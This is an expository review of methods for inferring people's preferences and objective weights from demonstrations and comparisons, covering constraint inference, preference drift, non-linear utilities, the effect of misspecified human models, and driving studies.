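$$P(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{r}(\tau)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

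where $K$ is the number of types, $p_k$ is the share of trips made by type $k$, $\mathbf{w}_k$ is that type's weight vector and $C$ is the set of forbidden cells. $Z_k(C)$ adds up the exponential terms of every trip that avoids those cells. A trip through a forbidden cell has a probability of zero. MOCI repeats four steps until the fit stops improving:

1. For each trip, calculate the probability that each type made it.
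2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
3. Adjust each type's weights by the maximum-entropy gradient, counting a trip more heavily the more probably it belongs to that type.
4. Among the cells that nobody visited, forbid the one whose removal makes the recordings most probable, and continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

The last step works because forbidding a cell removes possible trips from $Z_k(C)$, which makes the recorded ones more probable. With a single type, if trips through an unvisited cell have total probability $q$ under the model, forbidding that cell raises the average log-probability of a recorded trip by $-\ln(1-q)$. At a threshold of 0.05, which Shah and colleagues used in one experiment, MOCI forbids any unvisited cell for which $q$ exceeds 4.9%.

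This explains how MOCI can infer false prohibitions. If 6% of trips enter a permitted cell, there is a 29% chance that none of 20 recorded trips enters it, and MOCI would then mark it as forbidden. With 100 recordings, the chance is 0.2%. Raising the threshold to 2.0, the highest value Shah and colleagues tried, gave the fewest false prohibitions. But at that threshold, MOCI can only mark a cell as forbidden if the model predicts that at least 86% of trips would enter it, so it would miss many real prohibitions.

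The main experiment used a 6 by 6 grid of grass, rocks, water and normal ground. One demonstrator preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and both had to reach the opposite corner without entering water. Each supplied 10 trips, which Shah and colleagues shuffled together without labels. MOCI marked the water cells as forbidden, but it also marked several permitted cells that neither demonstrator had visited, including one of normal ground near the top right.

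The recovered weights had the right signs. The grass-lover's weights were strongly positive on grass and negative on rocks and water, and the rock-lover's were positive on rocks and negative on grass and water. Shah and colleagues show the sizes only as bars on a chart and don't discuss the exchange rates. The weight on water is also hard to interpret. Once MOCI has forbidden the water cells, no allowed trip enters them, so their weight no longer affects the fit. Its negative value must come from earlier rounds, when the method still modeled the same avoidance as a penalty.

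Shah and colleagues also used a 5 by 5 grid to compare MOCI with two earlier methods that treat all the recordings as coming from one type of expert.

| Method | Error in prohibitions (mean squared) | Run-time |
|---|---|---|
| MOCI | 0.027 | 0.69 |
| Maximum likelihood constraint inference | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 8.90 |

If a forbidden cell counts as 1 and a permitted one as 0, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25. Another experiment suggests that most of MOCI's lead doesn't come from separating the two types. Over 50 random data sets, MOCI's average error was 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 when it had to fit all the trips with one, with standard deviations above 0.03. The single-type version therefore did about as well as the headline result.

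The two-type version also made each trip only about 3% more probable. If each data set had 20 trips, as in the main experiment, the total gain in log-probability was 0.66. An observer using Akaike's criterion to choose the number of types would have chosen one, because this common rule requires a gain of at least 1 for each added parameter. This matters because MOCI must be given the number of types in advance, which Shah and colleagues list as a limitation.

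In the experiment, entering water was physically impossible, so MOCI identified a physical barrier rather than a rule that the demonstrators chose to obey. A harder test would include a forbidden cell on an attractive route, a permitted cell that everyone dislikes, and a cell that demonstrators occasionally enter despite a heavy penalty. MOCI isn't designed for the last of these because it infers only absolute prohibitions. The experimenter would also vary the number of types without giving the learner that number, then separately score the prohibitions it infers, how it groups trips by type, and the relative weights it infers for each type.

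Comparisons offer another way to learn from people who disagree. *LEMUR* (Adikari and colleagues, 2026) learns both the objectives and the policies from several teachers with conflicting preferences, without a fixed rule for combining them. In simulated control and robot-arm tasks, the method did better than methods that merge the teachers' answers. The main tests used scripted teachers, whose priorities the experimenter knows, so researchers could use the same set-up to check whether each learned objective matches its teacher's priorities. A small experiment with people showed only that the method can work with human answers.

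### Priorities that change

A driver who has kept to the main road for weeks may suddenly start taking the shortcut because she has become more impatient. How quickly an observer notices this change depends on whether the observer's model allows her preferences to change.

Suppose a cautious driver takes the short cut on 20% of mornings and a hurried one takes it on 80%. An observer starts out thinking a driver is equally likely to be either, then sees her take the main road 20 mornings in a row. If the observer assumes that priorities never change, the odds are now about a trillion to one that she is cautious, and it would take 20 short cuts to bring them back to even. If the observer instead assumes a 5% chance of a switch each day, the probability that she is hurried settles at about 2%, then rises to 22% after one short cut and 57% after two. The drawback is that this observer can never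 be more than about 98% certain, however steady the driver is.

Dynamic Preference Inference, which Cao, Quan and colleagues describe in *Learning What Matters Now*, also keeps a probability distribution over the current weights. Despite the similar name, it isn't a version of DWPI, and it has no demonstrator: the agent adjusts its own weights. A network reads the last three states and returns a bell-shaped distribution, from which the agent draws eight candidate weight vectors. It then acts on the candidate with the highest predicted utility. Training pushes the distribution towards

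$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid\text{recent states})\propto p_0(\mathbf{w})\,e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{G}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting belief and $\mathbf{G}$ lists the totals that the agent expects to collect on each objective.

The formula favours weights under which the agent expects to do well, which aren't necessarily the weights anyone wants it to have. Suppose the agent expects totals of 2 for progress and −1 for hazards. With $\beta=1$, the value Cao and colleagues used, the exponential term is 3.3 times as large for weights of (0.9, 0.1) as for (0.5, 0.5). If new hazards lower the hazard total to −4, the ratio rises to 11. So as hazards get worse, the agent's belief shifts towards weights that count them less. Another training term, which aligns the weights with the expected totals, pushes the belief in the same direction.

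Cao and colleagues nevertheless report that the agent avoided hazards more after such an event. The policy network may have produced this change by itself, since it receives information about the hazards directly. Comparing the hazard weight before and after each event would show whether the inferred preferences contributed.

They tested the method in three worlds where events disrupt the agent's plans:

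- In Queue, the agent waits in line for food or pushes in. More people may arrive, service may slow down, or the agent may lose energy.
- In Maze, it has up to 200 steps to reach a goal. The remaining time may shrink by 30%, new hazards may appear, or each step may start using twice as much energy.
- In a modified version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot balances speed, control effort and energy.

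For Queue and Maze, the results below are averages over 200 episodes for each of ten random seeds. "Return" is the total reward on a single scale.

| Agent | Queue: success | Queue: return | Maze: success | Maze: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 10.1% | −4.2 | 1.1% | 16.2 |
| Weights set by a rule for each event | 25.1% | −3.5 | 0.01% | 10.4 |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 40.0% | 10.3 | 59.0% | 30.2 |
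| Trained only on return | 1.0% | 15.0 | 0.05% | 85.6 |
| Trained only on success | 46.9% | −5.6 | 61.1% | −15.3 |
| Told of events, weights updated at every step | 49.3% | 14.4 | 62.9% | 40.3 |

Dynamic Preference Inference easily beats fixed weights on both measures. Cao and colleagues also say it has a higher success rate than the agents in the last three rows, but their own figures contradict this for two of them. An agent trained only to succeed, with no preference inference, succeeded more often in both worlds. The better-supported claim is that the method does reasonably well on both measures, which neither single-purpose agent does.

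None of these scores compares the inferred weights with true ones. The worlds change the agent's circumstances, and even a person with constant priorities would behave differently when her circumstances changed. For example, a driver who takes the short cut only when she is about to miss an exam may give the same weight to being late on every trip.

An experimenter can change the agent's weights during a session in Traffic, so this world could be used to test whether a learner can distinguish a change in priorities from a change in road conditions. In some recordings, the experimenter would switch the agent from Always Safe to Always Fast in constant traffic, and in others, thin out the traffic without changing the weights. A good learner would detect a change of priorities only in the first set. The experimenter could count how many steps detection took and how many false alarms occurred.

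### A compromise that no weights select

In the original example, no weights make the side street the best of the driver's three routes, because it lies below the straight line between the other two. The three routes therefore form a concave Pareto front.

A driver can still have a good reason to choose it. Suppose she has to arrive within 9 steps and wants to break as few rules as possible. Her utility might be −1 for each breach and −5 for arriving late. This utility is non-linear in the number of steps because it drops by 5 at the tenth step but doesn't change with the earlier ones.

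| Plan | Average steps | Average breaches | Average utility of the journeys | Utility of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Side street | 9 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Main road | 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Short cut one day in four, otherwise main road | 9 | 0.5 | −4.25 | −0.5 |

The mixed plan meets the limit on average but makes her late three days out of four. It is better than the side street if only the average matters, but the side street is best if every journey has to be on time. With a weighted sum, averaging before or after scoring gives the same result, so the last two columns would always agree. Here they differ, and a learner that receives only averaged totals can't infer whether the driver was on time each day.

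Maximum-entropy inference gives a strange answer for a driver who always takes the side street. If weights must be zero or positive, the recordings are most probable when every weight is zero. The learner would infer that she has no preferences and picks among the three routes at random. If negative weights are allowed, it can explain her choice perfectly by inferring that she enjoys both delay and breaking rules.

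Malerba and Mannion, in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns* (2021), trained adjustable agents on such utilities in a version of the Item Gathering world. Besides the usual weighted sums, they used three families of utility:

- With a threshold, items of a colour count only once the agent has collected enough of them.
- With a dual threshold, they count up to a limit, after which more are worth nothing.
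- With a target, the agent tries to collect the objectives in a chosen proportion, and its score depends on the one that is furthest behind.

The value of the next item now depends on what the agent already has, so some agents also received their running totals as an input. Malerba and Mannion trained six agents for every combination of utility family, network size and input. They then tested each agent in one fixed layout for about 180,000 episodes, or far fewer for the target agents.

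With the second-largest network and no running totals, for example, dual-threshold agents found an average of 25.2 outcomes that none of their other outcomes beat on every objective, compared with 16.7 for agents trained on weighted sums. They also ended 30.6% of episodes with an outcome that no agent in the study had improved on, compared with 13.5%. But that outcome was the right one for their utility in only 38.7% of those episodes, compared with 62.4% for weighted-sum agents. Such an agent would be an unreliable demonstrator, because its behaviour would often reflect a different utility from the one the experimenter knows it has.

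Malerba and Mannion didn't try to infer utilities, but their world could support a test. An agent with a limit of two green items would leave a third even in the next cell, while an agent with a constant positive weight on green, large enough to justify a single step, would take it. Both agents might leave a third item that is far away, so the layouts have to include nearby items.

### What recent theory covers

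Much of the recent theory of learning several objectives from comparisons keeps the weighted sum. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala derive how many comparisons a learner needs to estimate a weight vector for $d$ objectives to within an error $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$. The number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

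so halving the error takes four times as many answers. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.0017, the size of the true time weight in the SUMO experiment, would take about 865 times as many. The result assumes that the compared runs differ in enough ways to reveal every weight, and that a weighted sum lies behind each choice. More answers from the driver on the side street would only make the learner more confident in a model that can't describe her.

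*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* includes a proof that optimising a learned reward leads to the best policy if that reward matches the teacher's preferences perfectly. In tests that included managing an energy system and driving on a multi-lane motorway, the method performed about as well as an oracle. Neither the proof nor the tests show what happens when the teacher's preferences have a form that the reward model can't represent.

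In the 2026 theory by Drago and colleagues, allowing two runs to be called incomparable makes the learner's search harder. They prove that no model of the answers can both meet their basic requirements and guarantee that the search has only one local optimum, so a learner may stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

The learner can't identify which learned score is which, and even unlimited answers wouldn't show how strongly two objectives conflict. With three or more objectives, the ambiguity is much worse. Suppose one run beats another by 3 on speed and equals it on safety and comfort. In the model by Drago and colleagues, the person's answers would have the same probabilities if the first run were worse by 1 on speed and better by 2 on both safety and comfort, because both sets of differences add up to 3 and have the same spread. The learner therefore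 can't distinguish a clear improvement from a real trade-off.

Their method also finds policies using weighted sums of the learned objectives, so it can recover the whole Pareto front only if the front is convex. If the front is not convex, the method could learn that the driver finds the short cut and the main road incomparable but still never offer her the side street.

An experimenter could test for this with a scripted teacher that has a known deadline, such as the 9-step limit, and compares routes in many layouts. One learner would fit a weighted sum to the teacher's answers, and another would fit a utility with a deadline. Both would then predict the teacher's choices in new layouts, including some where the middle route takes 10 steps instead of 9. The teacher would stop choosing the middle route in those layouts, but the weighted sum would treat the extra step like any other.

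## What do these tests show about real people's preferences?

Researchers can detect errors with artificial demonstrators that they would miss in recordings of people, because they know the demonstrators' true weights. The MWAL baseline wrongly put nearly all the weight on time. If the demonstrators had been people, nobody could have ruled out that they really were in a hurry. At the SUMO crossroads, researchers could detect the 25-fold error in the exchange rate between crashes and time only because they knew the true weights.

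If a learner fails with a cooperative demonstrator that has known preferences and chooses the way the learner expects, we have no reason to trust it with people. But failure can be misleading when the demonstrator chooses differently. For example, maximum-entropy inference assumes occasional mistakes, so a demonstrator that never makes them is the wrong test for it.

Simulation also helps find the cause of a failure. If an estimate from human driving looks odd, the list of objectives may be incomplete, the driver may have misread the traffic, or the learner's search may have stopped too early. In a simulator, the experimenter can change one of these at a time and see which affects the estimate.

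Success is harder to interpret, because the artificial demonstrator usually shares the learner's objectives, simulator and decision rule. For DWPI, the same trained agent produced both the training examples and the test demonstrations, and Lu and colleagues left human demonstrations to future work. The method in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) infers the weights of two interacting agents at once. It recovered weights that correlated strongly with the true ones in a maze game and a driving task. But the artificial agents followed the same model of interaction as the learner, so Tian and colleagues call the comparison with rival methods a sanity check.

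### A driver who misjudges speed

A learner's model is misspecified when it doesn't match how the demonstrator chooses. Suppose a driver cares only about time and collisions, and considers a collision as bad as losing 50 time steps. Crossing a busy road saves her 8 steps, so she should cross whenever the expected number of collisions is below 0.16. But she thinks the cars are slower than they are, and expects only a third of the collisions that occur. She therefore crosses whenever the true expected number is below 0.48.

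Suppose an observer knows the true collision risks and assumes that the driver does too. He sees her cross when the risk is 0.40 and go round when it is 0.50, and concludes that a collision is as bad to her as 16 to 20 time steps. More recordings would only make him more confident of a figure near 17. If she expected one in fifty of the collisions that occur, he would put the figure at one time step, and she would seem almost indifferent to hitting other cars.

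The error matters most when a machine acts on the estimate. A car with accurate sensors would still repeat her mistake if it used the estimated collision weight of 17 steps. It would cross at risks of up to 0.48, three times what she would accept if she could judge speeds properly.

A test with artificial demonstrators would reveal this problem only if the experimenter gave the demonstrator a false belief about the cars. DWPI's training includes imperfect demonstrations, but an agent that occasionally picks its second-best action makes a different kind of mistake from one that consistently misjudges speed.

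### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

An observer can't infer both the driver's weights and her mistakes from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns what she wants into what she does. Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

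More recordings of a person's behaviour don't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A machine also can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious policy, because for any policy, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the worst possible loss.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express an explanation, and apply it to explanations like these:

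- The driver wants to save time and avoid collisions, but misjudges the speed of cars.
- She wants nothing, and her habits happen to produce this driving.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to waste time and hit cars, and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.

The explanations in which the driver has no real preferences or makes no mistakes are among the shortest, because they need little beyond a record of the behaviour. The perverse explanation is about as long as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and reverses it again in the planner. The sensible explanation has to specify the driver's biases in detail, and biases can be intricate. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and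 the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so the results are limited to "reasonable" languages. The result about reversed signs is firmer, and is enough to show that simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their opposite.

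Preference inference avoids some of this through its conventions. If weights are positive and add up to 1, the driver must want something, and she can't want collisions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what a person wants or how rational she is, and observation can't supply them. Where weights may be negative, as in Item Gathering, the reversed explanation is possible again. Requiring positive weights also doesn't help with the driver who misjudges speed, because her real collision weight and the observer's estimate are both positive.

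Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The observer could also tell the driver the risk before each decision. If she then refuses to cross when the expected number of collisions is 0.3, a collision must be worse to her than about 27 time steps, which contradicts the estimate of 17. This inference still assumes that she understands and believes the number, but most people would find that easier to accept than the assumption that she judges speed perfectly.

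### How much does a small error in the model matter?

No model of human choice will be perfect, so we need to know how accurate it has to be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) show that a wrong model is harmless exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward function equivalent to the true one. Under one standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies. Under a stricter standard, they must rank all policies in the same order.

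The driver who underestimates speeds fails this condition because she crosses exactly when an accurate driver with a third of her collision weight would, and that driver's weights rank routes differently from hers. But a driver who is just less consistent than the learner assumes behaves like one whose weights are all smaller by the same factor, which does not change any ranking.

This is why the wrong value of $\beta$ in the earlier example didn't affect the exchange rate between time and the combined weight of a breach and the risk it carries. It distorted only how weight was split between rules and collisions, and that split came from the convention that weights add up to 1.

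Equivalence is a blunt standard, since it treats a tiny error and an enormous one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that some very small errors in a model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward:

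- If the demonstrator's policy differs slightly from the one the model predicts, no continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1. Maximum-entropy models are continuous.
- If the learner has the discount factor slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.
- The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how the demonstrator thinks the world responds to actions. The driver who misjudges speed is a case of this.

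The result for discounting depends on gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose each position on the map has a value, and at each step the driver gains 0.9 times the value of the position she enters and loses the value of the one she leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, these gains and losses add up to the same total on every journey from a given start, so they don't affect her choices and the learner can't detect them. If her discount factor is really 0.91, they leave a remainder of 0.01 times the value of each position she enters. With values around 1,000, the remainder is about 10 per step, which is far larger than a time penalty of 0.1.

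A learner in Traffic is less exposed to this danger because it can adjust only five weights on events, so it can't return a reward function that assigns a separate value to every position. Skalse and Abate mention that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward has to be among those that remain. Nobody can be sure that a real driver's reward is among them.

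Even with only a few weights, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong weights, though a small error does this only when the true and assumed factors lead to different choices. In the original example, a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the driver on the main road, and an observer who assumes no discounting would infer a range of weights that excludes her true ones. If her discount factor were 0.99, she would still take the short cut, and the observer's conclusion would be correct.

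Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin with a negative result. For any recording of continuous actions, such as steering, and any model, they can construct a demonstrator who differs from the model as little as one likes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. However, they construct her after seeing the recording and give her a peculiar attraction to exactly the actions it contains, and they consider such a person unlikely.

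For better-behaved demonstrators they prove a limit on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w}\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts for the true weights. The constant $c$ describes how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the weights. Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the limit, so work on better models of people pays off.

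Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and don't establish whether their condition on $c$ normally holds. They also reject the squared distance between rewards as a measure, because doubling every weight can make that distance very large without changing any choice, while two nearly equal sets of very small weights can rank policies in opposite orders.

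For preference inference, the most serious of these objections is the one about $c$. If $D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 1, the average squared error can't exceed 0.02. If $c$ is 0.001, the limit is 20, which is uninformative because the squared distance between two sets of positive weights that each add up to 1 can never exceed 2. A driver who stays away from traffic behaves almost identically under many collision weights, so $c$ is close to zero and the limit is useless for the collision weight, which matters most.

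Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on simulated demonstrators with biases. In small grid worlds, the demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a larger reward. Some demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward rose with the difference between actual and predicted behaviour, but a small difference never produced a very large error.

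Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players steer a falling spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all the players together, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce models of human play that varied in accuracy. The more accurate models gave better estimates of the pad's position.

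This landing game is a rare test with people in which the right answer is known, because the game sets the goal. But the goal is a location, the landing pad, whereas preference inference estimates how someone weighs one objective against another. The most accurate models were also built by imitating human play. Building such a model for drivers would require recordings of people whose weights were already known.

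People's mistakes may distort inferences about their preferences less than a learner's wrong assumptions about those mistakes. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases in randomly generated worlds and a car environment. They compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed the maximum-entropy kind of error. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a poor reward because a better one was too far away for it to see, and the learner with the wrong model concluded that the poor reward was nearly as good.

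Researchers have tried to build more realistic models of human behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists work on people who discount the future unevenly and on people who avoid or seek risk, as well as an attempt to learn the biases from data, which ran into significant practical difficulties. Each addition removes one known error, so an observer that models discounting better would still be wrong about the driver who misjudges speed.

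### The same merges, different weights

Tian and colleagues also applied their method to 45 encounters from INTERACTION, a collection of recorded road traffic. Each encounter took place at a forced merge, where one car has to enter a lane that another already occupies. They used 30 to infer the weights of three objectives (progress, comfort and safety) and kept 15 for testing. Each learner inferred one set of weights for the merging drivers and another for the drivers already in the lane.

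The learners differed in how they expected the two drivers to reason about each other:

- In the method of Tian and colleagues, a driver at level 0 treats the other car as a stationary object. A driver at level 1 expects the other to be at level 0, a driver at level 2 expects level 1, and so on. The learner infers each driver's level along with the weights.
- One rival method gives every driver level 1.
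- The other rival method makes one driver the leader and the other the follower in advance, and assumes that each already knows what path the other will take.

On the same 30 encounters, the method with inferred levels indicated that merging drivers balance all three objectives, while drivers in the lane care mainly about progress and comfort. The method with a fixed level indicated that both groups care mainly about safety and comfort. The leader-follower method gave the same result for merging drivers, but for drivers in the lane it gave two answers, one favouring safety and the other progress, depending on the random starting point of the search.

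A simplified calculation shows why the model of reasoning matters so much. Suppose a driver in the lane keeps her speed as another car merges, which saves her 2 seconds. If she was 99% sure that the other car would give way, she accepted a 1% risk of a crash, so she considers a crash at most as bad as losing 200 seconds. If she thought there was a 20% chance that it would not give way, the limit is 10 seconds. The same driving gives limits that differ by a factor of 20, depending on what the observer assumes she expected.

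Nobody knows these drivers' true weights, so Tian and colleagues compared how well each method reproduced the 15 test encounters.

| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Correct on who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Fixed level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

The percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 of the 15 encounters. The lead over the fixed-level method is three encounters, which could easily be luck, though the distances also show a lead.

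A good score also supports only the combination of weights and model of reasoning, not either one alone. Different weights with a different kind of reasoning might predict the same merges, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Tian and colleagues add that their weights fit the common experience that drivers with right of way leave safety to others. That makes the result plausible, but someone who judges weights by their plausibility can't learn anything surprising about drivers.

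A driver's level may not be constant either. Tian and colleagues' method gives each driver one level throughout, but they noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for dominance at the start of an encounter. The inferred weights also describe roles, so they don't show how much two drivers in the same role differ.

### Ten pairs of drivers in a corridor

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, collected much more driving from fewer people. Twenty paid participants, in ten pairs who already knew each other, drove small single-seat electric vehicles around an indoor course while they talked. They drove in both directions, with and without cones in the way, for 409 minutes in total. The aim was to build a planner that keeps two such vehicles side by side so that the passengers can talk.

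The objectives included speed, acceleration, progress, distance from the partner and position in the lane. For most, the score measured how much the vehicle deviated from a preferred value, such as a speed that depends on how sharply the path bends. Morales and Ferreri took 900 samples from the recordings. For each sample, the planner generated a set of possible movements over the next 3 seconds, and the learner treated the one nearest to the real movement as the driver's choice. The learner then found the weights that made these choices most probable under a maximum-entropy model.

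To test the weights, the researchers repeated the fit ten times, each time leaving out one pair and predicting that pair's choices. The score is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave the real choice, so higher scores are better.

| Weights | Data scored | Average log-probability | Typical probability of the real choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted without the tested pair | Pairs left out | −3.360 | 3.5% |
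| Fitted to all pairs | All pairs | −3.346 | 3.5% |
| Equal weights | All pairs | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Random choice | All pairs | −4.774 | 0.8% |

The probabilities are low because there were many similar movements to choose from, about 118 if the random score reflects a typical set. On average, the real choice ranked at 0.898 on a scale where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance, or roughly 13th out of 118. The score hardly fell for pairs not used in training, so the weights reflect something these drivers have in common.

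It is less clear how much of this success comes from the weights. Equal weights already achieve about 70% of the improvement over random choice, which must come from the list of objectives and their preferred values. The remaining 30% may partly reflect a better estimate of how consistent the driver is, rather than of the driver's priorities, because larger weights describe a more consistent driver in this model. Comparing the fitted weights with equal weights multiplied by the best common factor would separate the two effects.

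The menu of movements came from the planner, not the drivers. In a separate comparison of 300 recorded moments, the best movement on the menu ended an average of 1.06 metres from the driver's actual position 3 seconds later, though the median was 0.26 metres. When drivers do something that isn't on the menu, the learner infers a choice they didn't make.

The learner also scored each movement against the partner's actual future path, as if the driver had known it. Morales and Ferreri did this so that errors in predicting the partner's path would not affect the weights. Tian and colleagues criticise the same assumption in leader-follower methods because it leaves out how drivers respond to each other. The assumption is probably more reasonable for two acquaintances in conversation than for strangers at a merge.

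One apparent preference came from the vehicle's governor, which stopped the drivers from going faster than 1.24 metres per second. Their speeds cluster at that limit. Their median speeds gave a preferred speed of 1.09 on straight stretches, but Morales and Ferreri considered this too low because the drivers might have gone faster without the governor, so they set the planner's preferred speed to 1.24. A learner that didn't account for the governor could have inferred from the cluster that the drivers all preferred that speed.

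Several fitted weights were also changed, because a fit to single moments misses problems that build up during a run, such as two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The finished planner's weights are partly an engineering choice, so its behaviour is not a clean test of what the learner inferred.

In simulation, the planner matched the drivers' speed. On the other two measures, sideways separation and stagger along the route, it differed from the pooled drivers by more than a typical pair of drivers did. The drivers alternated every few seconds between a close diagonal formation and a wider side-by-side one. The planner has a single preferred separation, so it stayed between the two formations.

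It also held a formation suitable for conversation for 81% to 92% of the time in a clear corridor, compared with 53% to 56% for the drivers. Morales and Ferreri consider this an improvement for the system's purpose. But they had instructed the drivers to stay side by side and talk, and the drivers held the formation only about half the time. Their driving doesn't show whether they were balancing the instruction against other wishes or found the formation hard to hold.

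### What can take the place of known weights?

Without known weights, researchers have to rely on indirect checks, each of which misses some errors. The most common check is whether the fitted weights predict new choices. How much this shows depends on how the new choices differ from those used for fitting. Morales and Ferreri tested on new people in the same corridor, which shows that the weights aren't peculiar to a few pairs. Fitting the weights in the clear corridor and then predicting the same pairs' choices among the cones would be a harder test of whether the weights describe priorities, because the cones change the trade-offs.

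The observer's figure of 17 time steps for the driver who misjudges speed would pass many such tests, because it predicts her crossings on any road where she underestimates the risk by the same factor. It fails only where her judgement improves, for example when the cars are standing still or a display shows the real risk. Tests should therefore vary what the person can see and know, as well as the layout.

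Comparing methods is useful mainly when they disagree. The three sets of weights inferred from the same merges can't all be right, and anyone who had used only one method would not have noticed the problem. If the methods had agreed, the result would still depend on the assumptions they shared. For example, every method that uses the true risks instead of the risks the driver perceives will misjudge her preferences in the same way.

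Researchers can also record the same person again and check whether the weights stay the same. In the corridor study, each pair made eight to ten recordings, enough to fit weights to each half and compare them. Large differences would mean that the estimate is too noisy to describe a person or that the person's priorities had changed. Small differences wouldn't prove the estimate right, since a consistent misjudgement would also produce consistent weights.

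A different test is to have a person ride in or watch a car that acts on her inferred weights, then ask whether she approves of how it drives. This would expose the error about speed, because the driver would be alarmed by a car that crossed at a risk of 0.48. But people may want a car to be more careful than they are, so they might rate a car that follows their own priorities below one that doesn't. Passengers can also judge only what they experience, so a pleasant ride is little evidence of how the car weighs a crash against a delay.

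An experiment could give real people known weights by paying them according to how they play. In Traffic, for example, participants could lose one cent per time step and 50 cents per collision, and the learner would have to recover the 50-to-1 ratio from their play. The *Lunar Lander* study did something similar with a single goal. The payments would determine only part of what the players want, since some might hate hitting cars regardless of the money. But the players would show real misjudgements, habits and lapses. If the learner estimated a ratio of 17 instead of 50, the experimenter could show the players the true risks and see whether the estimate changed.
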